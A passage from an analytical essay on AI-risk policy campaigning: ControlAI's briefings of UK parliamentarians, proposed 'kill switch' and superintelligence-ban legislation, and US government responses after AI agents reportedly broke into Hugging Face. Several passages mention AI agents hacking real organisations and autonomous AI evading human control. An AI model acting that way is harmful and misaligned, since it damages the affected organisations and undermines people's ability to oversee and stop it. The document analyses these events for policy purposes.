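| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |

On this measure ControlAI only matches Zero Hour and is well behind the other two. But those two had large advantages. Friends of the Earth had at least 10 people working on Parliament and 200,000 members of the public writing to MPs. Before the People's Pledge launched, a poll already showed 61% support for an EU referendum. When ControlAI began, only one serving legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Recruiting 46 MPs to such an unfamiliar cause with three staff is still a considerable achievement.

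MPs risk little by signing a campaign's motion or statement, though the risk varied between campaigns. Most who backed the Big Ask only added their names to a parliamentary motion, which commits nobody to anything, yet the campaign ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, after 64% of MPs had signed. An MP who signs ControlAI's statement about human extinction may face some mockery. The 46 MPs who have signed it are about 7% of the Commons, far too few to pass anything without the government's help.

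ControlAI has also tried its method abroad. According to lgonza, one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings on AI risk followed, and ControlAI staff testified at them. Andrea attributes the hearings to the group's work. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices over a similar period. This suggests that access doesn't depend on one talented adviser or on conditions unique to Westminster, but it doesn't show whether the meetings will lead to laws.

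### Debates in the House of Lords

Parliamentarians' actions after signing are better evidence than their signatures. García Martínez reports that in December 2025 MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and raised extinction risk in committee meetings. In January the House of Lords held two debates on the subject.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first by asking how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. According to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), he cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, that autonomous AI systems might in future evade human control. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second by asking about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI.

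Lord Hunt began his speech by thanking ControlAI for its support, as the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) shows, so he did not act entirely on his own. He did choose to spend parliamentary time on the subject, which takes more commitment than signing a statement. ControlAI's supporters sometimes present such actions as spontaneous, and some may have been. García Martínez writes that public statements by signatories drew in people whom the group had never contacted.

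Other events may also have prompted the debates. A peer who takes little notice of campaign groups might pay attention to the head of MI5. García Martínez herself thinks harms such as sexualised AI deepfakes led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was good enough. The briefings may have mattered most by preparing people to respond to news like this, but we can't tell from her account how much of the change the briefings caused.

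### What became of the amendment

On 18 March 2026, Sobel and 11 other MPs from three parties proposed adding a clause to the government's cyber security bill, which was already before Parliament. The clause, which ControlAI helped draft, became known as the "kill switch" amendment.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text of the clause, which would have allowed ministers to give themselves the power to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. A situation would have counted as an emergency only if an AI system had helped to compromise important computer networks in a way that was reasonably likely to disrupt essential services, weaken national security, or kill or injure people on a large scale. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse a shutdown. Ministers could have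 chosen never to take the power, but they would have had to report to Parliament every six months on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of "superintelligent AI".

Sobel spoke when the Commons debated the bill on 16 June. MPs voted down three other proposed changes but never voted on his, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. They then passed the bill.

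Two peers, Baroness Kidron and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, brought the idea back over the summer with a revised version of the clause. It appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments proposed up to 21 August. ControlAI names Clement-Jones as a supporter of its campaign. He called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

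The new Lords version is better in at least one respect: it covers any AI system operating from a data centre, whether or not its developer has released it. Sobel's clause applied only to AI that a substantial number of people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, could already use, so it would not have covered a model that a company was still testing privately. Lieu's kill-switch bill in Congress might similarly have missed the breach of Hugging Face. The Lords version also places duties on both AI companies and data centres, and anyone who fails to comply could face up to two years in prison.

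Kidron proposed a separate clause that goes further and would require the AI Security Institute to assess and approve certain AI products before companies could offer them in the UK. Peers proposed these changes for Grand Committee, where they don't hold votes, so the sponsors of a disputed amendment have to bring it back at a later stage if they want a decision.

### What became of the bill to ban superintelligence

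On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK, restrict work that could lead to it, and require the government to seek an international ban. It defines superintelligence by its ability to get around or disable the human authorities responsible for national security, and doesn't rely on a test score or a date.

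The government said it would not support Sobel's bill because a ban was not the "right approach", but it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill was a private member's bill, which is one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law without the government's support, because the government controls most of Parliament's time (Out-Law, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). MPs often use them to draw attention to an issue, and Sobel wrote that his would compel the government to reckon with the threat.

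If he meant the bill only to draw attention, it has partly succeeded, since it forced the government to state a position. It is much harder to say whether the bill made regulation more likely. Ministers who have publicly rejected a ban may find it easier to offer the narrower measures as a compromise. They may also cite the proposed ban to dismiss the campaign as extreme.

### Backbenchers and ministers

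Sobel, Hunt and the other signatories have taken almost every step open to a parliamentarian without government office. They have signed a statement, made speeches, asked questions and proposed legislation. Most of these steps took little effort, and none needed a minister's permission. The experiments in Brazil and the American cities suggest that officials would take steps like these and stop where they need someone else's agreement.

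The AI industry has concentrated on ministers, who can give that agreement. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI, meetings with industry outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Google alone had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 held with everyone outside the industry. ControlAI's campaign set out to reach backbenchers, so these figures don't show that it tried to see ministers and failed. It has also briefed the Prime Minister's office.

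Ministers don't seem to need convincing that superintelligence is possible. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on gathering evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In the Lords, a minister declined to speculate about future legislation, according to Westminster Brief. The government's reluctance to regulate must therefore come from something else, such as fear of driving away investment or a belief that research is enough for now. More briefings on extinction risk would probably not change either.

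lgonza nevertheless concludes that ControlAI's outreach is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The assessment supports a narrower claim, which is that the group recruits parliamentarians cheaply. To get from there to a lower risk, a donor has to estimate how much those parliamentarians raise the chance of a law, and how much the law would help. In terms of the earlier worked example, the 48.5% of politicians who signed after a meeting should not be mistaken for s, the share of an adviser's recommendations that officials carry out. The statement's one request to the government was for binding rules, and so far the government has not introduced them.

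ControlAI's defenders could reply that two years is too soon to judge. The Big Ask took three and a half years to produce a law, with far more people and on an issue that most politicians already accepted. ControlAI had to explain the problem before it could ask anyone to solve it. This defence is reasonable, but a campaign that was never going to succeed could make it too. Donors could ask the group to say in advance what it expects to achieve by a certain date, such as a government amendment or a formal consultation on binding rules, and then judge it by whether that happens.

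### Giving lawmakers something to do

During one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what he could do about the problem. "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do," he told her. She now raises practical next steps much earlier in meetings, because a lawmaker who hears only about an enormous danger may find it discouraging or irrelevant to his job.

Leicht makes much the same complaint about forecasts as Sarma and colleagues. This parliamentarian needed someone to explain which of his powers were useful, such as asking a minister a question or adding his name to an amendment. A more accurate forecast of when superintelligence will arrive would not have helped him.

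A minister who asked the same question would need a longer answer, with a draft law, an estimate of its costs, a body that could enforce it and some idea of how companies and other governments would respond. ControlAI has written a draft law, but it is for a ban that the government has rejected. Ministers may find the shutdown powers easier to accept, since they resemble the narrower security measures that the government says it is exploring. The powers would also fit into a bill that the government already wants to pass, and the changes that American cities adopted most readily were ones that fit into something already under way.

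## Whether governments respond to incidents more than to forecasts

By the summer of 2026, neither forecasts nor ControlAI's briefings had produced a law on superintelligence. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Within ten weeks, members of Congress had introduced one bill and were working on others, and six companies had signed a safety accord with President Trump. If governments learn mainly from incidents like the break-in, forecasters and advocates can achieve little before one happens except to prepare the response.

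An incident here is a case where an AI system harmed someone or broke into a real organisation. The last column of the table gives the most likely cause of each action, though there is often little evidence for it.

| Date | Action | Reason given | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | UK announces a summit on AI safety | Make sure AI develops safely | New models and expert warnings |
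| July 2023 | White House obtains voluntary pledges from seven companies | Protect Americans' rights and safety | New models and expert warnings |
| June 2026 | Trump orders voluntary government checks of advanced models | Innovation and security | What models could already do in cyberattacks |
| July 2026 | House members introduce a "kill switch" bill | Prevent "catastrophic harm" | The Hugging Face incident |
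| September 2026 | Three senators work on a safety bill | None in public | A researcher's resignation |
| September 2026 | US and China agree to talks on AI | Prevent misunderstandings, share warnings | Unclear |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Companies "have to self-police" | Incidents, and companies' fear of stricter rules |
| October 2026 | Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force | Keep America ahead, protect Americans | The accord and the pressure behind it |

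Officials did not cite a forecast of when AGI will arrive as a reason for acting. But the first three actions came before the breach, so incidents can't explain them.

### Britain and the United States in 2023

In 2023 governments responded to new technology and to warnings about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

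No leading company paused. But eight days after the second statement appeared, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the summit, and he quoted the statement in a speech that October. This is unusually direct evidence that a warning reached a head of government, though it doesn't prove that the warning caused the summit. Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of three AI companies in May, before the statement came out, and he wanted Britain to lead the world in AI regulation.

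The statement also asked for much less than the letter. Sunak could agree that extinction was a priority without stopping anyone from doing anything.

In July, President Biden's staff announced pledges from seven AI companies. The pledges were meant to manage AI's risks and protect people's rights and safety, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, later told a reporter that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had added to the president's worries about AI.

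This attention didn't last. According to the news site MeriTalk, the declaration from Sunak's summit had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety and fair access, while the declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed voluntary measures led by industry. The British and American governments had both changed by then, so the lack of an incident is only one possible explanation for the shift.

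### A vice president who read the forecast

The forecast *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and in May Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could lead a pause in AI development if one became necessary. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and overtake the US.

*AI 2027* describes a race between the United States and China in which haste leads to disaster. A reader can conclude either that both countries should slow down or that America has to win. Vance seemed more worried about losing. By September 2026 he was warning that calls for regulation might be a Trojan horse for companies that would profit from it, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese summary of American reporting.

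The forecast got past the stages at which most warnings fail. Vance, who is close to the president, read it and took it seriously enough to discuss it in public, but nothing he has said shows that it changed a policy. One reader is too few to support a general rule, and he may have given private advice that nobody has reported.

### From the June order to the September bills

Trump's June order created a voluntary way for the government to examine advanced models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring described the order as "seemingly in reaction" to the models' cybersecurity risks (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). If that is right, officials responded to what AI could already do, before the summer's incidents became public. Researchers can supply evidence of what models can already do by testing them, without anyone getting hurt. This evidence is easier for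 a sceptical official to accept than a forecast, because she doesn't have to trust a prediction.

The clearest response to an incident was the "kill switch" bill that Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes the bill as following the "unprecedented" breach. Lieu gave a broader reason, saying the law was needed to stop AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). He had signed a statement about extinction from AI long before the breach, so the incident probably affected when he acted more than what he believed.

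The breaches also gave Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, a new argument for a position he already held. At a hearing on 30 September, he promised a bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A year earlier, he and the Democrat Dick Durbin had introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers over harmful products.

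In 2025, Ted Cruz led a push in the Senate to stop states from regulating AI. But by 10 September 2026 he was working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. People with knowledge of the negotiations said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI was getting out of control. LaCasse relays their account from the news site Semafor in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, although in his headline he attributes Congress's focus on AI to cyberattacks.

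Both explanations may be right. A resignation in a quiet month might have attracted little notice, but Coxon left while senators were reading about agents breaking into companies. He had also given up his job to warn people, so Vance's suspicion that companies want regulation for profit did not apply to him. But the account comes from anonymous sources, and none of the three senators has publicly confirmed it.

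Appeals from people still inside the industry had less obvious results. Employees of the leading AI companies signed their open letter in the summer. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators in companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Two days later Trump called the worries about AI the latest hoax, according to 24h.

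### How the White House accord came about

The accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September began at a state dinner for Xi Jinping on 24 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat beside the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and they discussed concerns over AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, drafted a set of principles and sent them to other executives. This account comes from NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026), which relies on Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026). Gold cites an unnamed source.

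The accord fits on one page. Its signatories agreed to four layers of checks, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

| Who checks | What they do |
|---|---|
| Staff who train and release models | Control cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| A separate internal team | Makes sure the controls work and fixes faults |
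| An outside auditor | Independently tests the controls |
| An independent committee of the board | Reads the audits and makes the company act on them |

The wording about hacking strongly suggests that the summer's incidents had some influence. Several executives at the meeting had also called for slower development after those incidents, according to Associated Press' *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the incidents seem to have had their effect partly by making stricter regulation more likely. In August, Zuckerberg had phoned Trump to oppose a proposal for an independent AI regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, 24h reports. A voluntary accord gave Trump something to announce without creating such a regulator.

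Trump's explanation was that companies understood they had to police themselves. Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle" the technology. Neither statement suggests that he had come to share Amodei's fears. He called the pact "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

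The new accord looks modest compared with the pledges of 2023, when seven companies promised to let outside experts test their models. It adds auditors and a role for company boards, both useful if they work. It is still voluntary, even though AI agents had already broken into several organisations. It includes something like Amodei's proposal for evaluators, but not his proposal to coordinate the pace of development. Zuckerberg, who wrote the draft, thinks each company should set its own pace.

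### Talks with China

Amodei and Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Two days later, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The briefing probably did not cause this, since officials normally negotiate such agreements well before a summit.

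Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test models, keep human judgement in control and have the two sides warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The last aim may reflect the events of the summer. But Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024, without any AI incident prompting them, that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

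In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent described the agreement on television, but it did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The employees' letter had asked for help with pacing AI development, but neither government has announced a limit on the pace. On the day he signed the accord, Trump said he had not wanted to do much with China because America was ahead.

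### What followed in October to December

Trump presented the Super Intelligence Force as the next step after the accord, and said it would keep America in the lead and protect Americans. The force was told to review how the government learns of breaches, which again suggests that the incidents shaped part of its work. It met in late October to consider whether existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, Baker Botts reports.

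On 3 December officials and the six signatories agreed on deadlines. The companies will set up internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for their controls by the end of the year. Minimum standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). With these deadlines, outsiders can check what was a vague promise, at least if the companies publish what they have done.

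Other events pushed Congress towards different AI policies. After the scandal over Huang, members of both parties sought stricter controls on chip exports in the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Congress took up these measures in response to a spy scandal and people's electricity bills, which give legislators little information about whether people could lose control of AI.

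### Why the order of events proves little

Exactly ten weeks passed between OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July and the accord on 29 September. If ten notable AI events fell at random in that period, a government action on a randomly chosen day would have about a 65% chance of coming within a week after at least one of them, even if none had any effect. An action that soon follows an incident is therefore weak evidence by itself that the incident prompted it.

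The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI companies shows how easily the order of events can mislead people about why a government acted. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, though Baker Botts describes it as part of the pressure that grew after the breach. The breach may have widened the investigation or given officials a reason to confirm it publicly, but OpenAI's disclosure can't have started it.

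Officials' explanations also don't reliably show whether an incident or a forecast persuaded them. A congressman who wants support for a bill will talk about a hack that voters have heard of, even if a briefing two years earlier convinced him. A history built from public statements will therefore overstate the influence of incidents relative to briefings. Forecasters have the opposite incentive, and may assume that any official who read a forecast acted because of it.

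The different responses to the same incidents are more informative. After the summer, Hawley wanted new liability laws, Trump wanted self-policing, and British ministers rejected a ban on superintelligence but were exploring narrower measures. They all had access to the same news, but their responses depended heavily on what they already believed and the pressures they faced. This fits Elmore's argument that an alarming incident mainly helps a campaign among people who have already heard its case, though Cruz may be an exception.

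### Who had a text ready

Several proposals existed before the breach. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week at the start of June when Trump issued his order, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation and Altman met congressional leaders. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had a draft of their Great American AI Act that same week. In Britain, the shutdown powers that ControlAI helped draft dated from March.

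Having a draft ready let politicians respond quickly, but none of these bills had become law by early December. Lieu introduced his bill so soon after OpenAI's disclosure that his office had probably done some of the work beforehand. Hawley was still promising his new bill ten weeks after the disclosure.

Zuckerberg went from an idea to a signed accord in five days. He had access to the speaker and the president, he asked for nothing that needed a vote, and most of the ideas were already familiar. Groups such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute want compulsory audits of every company that builds the most advanced models (Associated Press). Zuckerberg's draft included audits but did not make them compulsory.

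Advocates who wait for an incident will probably find that companies bring a draft too. A group that had already agreed on a one-page text with a few friendly officials might have got a stricter version to Trump, but it would still have needed someone who could bring it to the lunch. This is a reason to meet officials regularly between incidents, even if most of those meetings seem to achieve nothing.

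### British plans for a pandemic

British governments had accepted the forecast of a pandemic for years before Covid. Pandemic influenza was at or near the top of the official list of risks. In October 2016 ministers and officials rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations when the virus arrived. In its 2024 report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the inquiry found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work. The officials believed the warning but put business that seemed more urgent first, and ministers might neglect AI for the same reason, even after a briefing that convinced them.

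Politicians may win more votes by responding generously to a disaster than by preventing it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing beforehand, even though the paper estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

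Some of the British preparation was still useful. After Cygnus, officials drafted a pandemic influenza bill, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act. Parliament passed the act within six days of its introduction in March 2020. Without the draft, civil servants would have had to write much more of this long emergency law while the virus was spreading.

But they had prepared for influenza, and the inquiry concluded that Britain had planned for the wrong pandemic. Its plans focused on coping with the effects of an illness that officials assumed they could not stop. When ministers ordered people in England to stay at home, they used powers from a 1984 public health law instead of the new act. An AI bill written for one kind of incident could also be poorly suited to another.

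South Korea was better prepared for Covid than Britain because it had learned from a smaller outbreak. In 2015 the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people there, and the government was slow to test for it. Afterwards the government changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and it approved the first Covid test under that system in early February 2020. British officials held an exercise on MERS in 2016, but Britain had not had an outbreak, and they did not build a comparable testing system.

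The Hugging Face breach, like the MERS outbreak, was serious enough to reveal weaknesses without being a national catastrophe. South Korea had its emergency testing law in place about a year after MERS. Nearly five months after the breach, the main US federal response was still an accord that companies could leave at any time.

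## How spreading AI forecasts can do harm

Telling people that AGI is close could backfire. If AGI doesn't arrive when predicted, they may ignore the next warning. If they believe the forecast, they may decide to build AGI before anyone else does. Campaigners may also ask for a pause too early for it to do much good, or choose a message that persuades few people to act. Some evidence supports each worry, but for the first two it is mostly indirect.

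### When a predicted date passes quietly

In 2023, when hundreds of AI scientists and company leaders were warning of extinction from AI, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. The writer thought AI that could threaten human survival was probably more than 10 years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. In that case, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some everyday harms but nothing close to a catastrophe, and the politicians who had backed the warnings might be embarrassed. Leaders might then be harder to convince a second time, just as the dangerous period was beginning.

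A commenter replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 even if transformative AI were decades away, so few people would think the warnings silly. The original writer called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter expected that people who benefited from impressive AI and saw little large-scale harm would conclude that the "doomers" had slowed down something wonderful.

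So far events have supported the first commenter. AI has improved faster than most specialists expected, and AI agents have broken into real organisations, so the warnings of 2023 still look reasonable. But concern can fade even when no forecast has failed. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed over 10,000 people in five countries, reported that public concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The best-known forecasts of short timelines could not yet have failed, so the fall probably had other causes, unless the earlier survey asked a different question and the two figures aren't comparable.

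Weather warnings provide better evidence that false alarms can lead to deaths. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where more of the recent warnings had been false. But residents there had heard many separate warnings and could see which ones were false. AGI forecasters give one long warning and revise its date, so it is harder to tell when a false alarm has happened.

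*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the discussion site LessWrong, proposed that if 2028 arrives and the situation feels basically as it did in 2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Commenters objected that little change by 2028 would prove little. One wrote that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that about 80% of recorded predictions did not fit a 2028 test. Another preferred 2032 or 2034 for the test, because they expected the growth of computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived.

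But the public mostly hears the shortest forecasts. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that also expected AGI around 2027, each had its own website and had reached far more ordinary readers than other predictions. Another commenter thought this bias made some sense, because governments have to act now if AGI is near, but expected many people to believe that specialists had confidently predicted short timelines and to hold it against them later.

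Another commenter suspected that *AI 2027* had used an early date to frighten readers. One of its authors replied that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short, and that he now saw a 50% chance of it happening by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier again, so an uneventful 2028 would count against the project more than under its 2025 forecasts.

How much trust a forecaster should lose depends on how confident she was. Suppose a minister thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be the one who understands AI. The sceptic gave AGI a 2% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and it does not arrive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives these results:

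| Chance the forecaster gave AGI by the end of 2028 | Chance that she is the one who understands AI, after a quiet 2028 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

If AGI doesn't arrive by 2028, a forecaster who gave it a 30% chance should lose only a little trust. But a minister who remembers only "AGI by 2028" will judge her as harshly as a forecaster who said 90%.

### Forecasts that encourage a race

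In a comment on Elmore's post, titotal asked why people who worry about AI safety try to convince the public that timelines are short. An investor who believed them but didn't care about extinction would rush to put money into AI, which could make AGI arrive sooner and more dangerously.

Ben West replied that he had worried about this before publishing a paper that Elmore might have had in mind, but that his fears didn't seem to have come true. In his experience, almost everyone who sincerely expects AI companies to become capable of imposing a worldwide dictatorship within five years is scared by it. Investors tend to take away the message that AI companies will multiply their revenue by 100. Most venture capital firms are too small to invest in the leading developers, so they back start-ups that build products on existing models. West also noticed no jump in Nvidia's share price when his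 paper came out.

This is some evidence that one paper did not start a rush, but West admitted that the people who contact him may not be typical. A large investor such as Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese group SoftBank, probably thinks he has better information anyway. One day's share price also can't show what happens when investors hear similar forecasts for several years.

Sarma and colleagues give a reason to expect a gradual effect. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may slow it or make people complacent. Their example is Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about how fast the number of components on a chip was growing. The American semiconductor industry later used it as a baseline for its plans. Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it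 would fall behind if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

A widely shared date for AGI could have a similar effect if each company treats it as the date its rivals will finish. The comparison has limits, because chipmakers usually had a fair idea of how to make the next generation of chips. If AGI needs a new idea, more money will pay for more people to search for it but can't guarantee that they find it on schedule. Sarma and colleagues also say that shared dates can help safety researchers and regulators coordinate their work.

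Some people have openly used the prospect of AGI to argue for going faster. In *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China and build the necessary data centres at home, though he also wanted much tighter security and thought a lead would leave time for safety work. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

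Neither case shows that a forecast changed a policy. People who already wanted to outcompete China may have found AGI a useful argument. But such arguments do have an audience, because Vance and some of the members of Congress who take AGI seriously already fear that China will get ahead.

The Manhattan Project grew partly out of a letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. The letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted at German interest. Roosevelt set up a committee, an early step towards the American bomb. Germany never came close to building one, and in 1945 Szilard petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first rejected published surrender terms. The physicists were right about the technology but overestimated Germany. People who forecast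 AGI should therefore be especially careful about what they say about China, because an official may remember that part best.

Elmore agreed with titotal. She thought campaigners should convince people that AI development is dangerous and needs great caution, rather than that superintelligence is imminent and there is no time left. She thought the exact level of risk or urgency matters little once someone puts the chance of catastrophe at around 5%. Campaigners who follow her advice might restrain an investor who has never thought about the danger, but they would do less to restrain Clayton, who already accepts that AI is risky and still wants America to be first.

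### Whether a push for a pause can come too early

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman objected mainly to pausing too early, whereas the version Kristoffersson put to Elmore was about pushing for a pause too early. Shulman expects progress to become far faster once AI can automate AI research. That is also when AI might hack the servers it runs on or undermine nuclear deterrence, so having two years for safety work instead of two months could make an enormous difference. He also expects politicians to have much clearer evidence of the danger by then and to be readier to act on it.

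An early pause could use up time that careful developers will need later. Suppose the most careful company is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for six months while the rival keeps working at its usual pace. The careful company will then have only three months to spare when AI begins to automate research. If both companies paused, the lead would still be nine months.

So Shulman's objection is strongest against voluntary pauses and pauses by a single country. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. The treaty Dickens wants would be such an agreement if those powers joined it.

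Shulman also ranked an early pause low among the things he would ask politicians for. He thought it would greatly annoy people who want AI's benefits soon and do little for safety, or even harm it. He preferred intensive alignment research and giving governments the ability to supervise developers and limit the worst corner-cutting. He liked the Biden administration's requirement that companies report on the training of powerful models, because it left a later pause possible.

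Will Aldred's reply to Kristoffersson relied on a 2022 passage by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger thought many people wrongly treat influence as a fixed stock to save up and use when it matters most. In his view, people gain influence when others see them get things done. Elmore likewise expected PauseAI to gain political capital through time and conversation. These replies address the worry that a campaign might exhaust its influence, but not Shulman's point about a careful company or country giving up its lead.

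The political science on presidents supports only part of Hubinger's claim. In *The President's Agenda* (1982), Paul Light found that a president's influence usually shrinks over a term, and he advised presidents to send Congress their priorities early. That is a good reason not to hoard influence, but it doesn't show that using influence creates more.

A political victory can also hurt the people who won it. *One Vote Out of Step?* (2012), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, found that House Democrats who had voted for President Obama's health care law did worse in the 2010 election, and estimated that the law may have lost their party its majority. The law survived. A campaign group, unlike a president, has no veto and no jobs to hand out, so it might lose less from a backlash, but the legislators who had helped it could lose their seats.

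A commenter, GideonF, replied with an argument that doesn't depend on political capital. He thought politicians were very unlikely to agree to a pause until AI had become much more prominent, which would probably happen close to the moment Shulman wants to wait for. If it doesn't, he argued, politicians are unlikely to agree at the crucial moment either. On this view, advocates today are mostly preparing a movement and an idea that can be influential later. He added that this approach carries real risks.

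One of those risks may be AI becoming prominent for the wrong reason. Voters could demand a halt because of electricity prices, as some of the local measures in November suggest, years before AI automates AI research. By Shulman's standard, a pause for that reason might come too early. But his argument for waiting is weaker than it was in 2024. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, the period he wanted to save a pause for may be close.

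Some people apply a similar argument to regulation in general. *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* describes the views of Ball, a former White House official who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. He thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive in under 20 years, and he considers the use of AI for bioweapons research a real threat. But he opposes regulation for now, because the wrong rules could lock society into a bad political and economic order. A campaigner could agree with him about much of the danger and still not get his support for a bill.

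### Messages that leave the public unmoved

Even a believable warning may not persuade anyone to act. In its funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, planned to test messages experimentally. In March 2026, the lab ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults and measured how willing they were to act after reading about different harms from AI.

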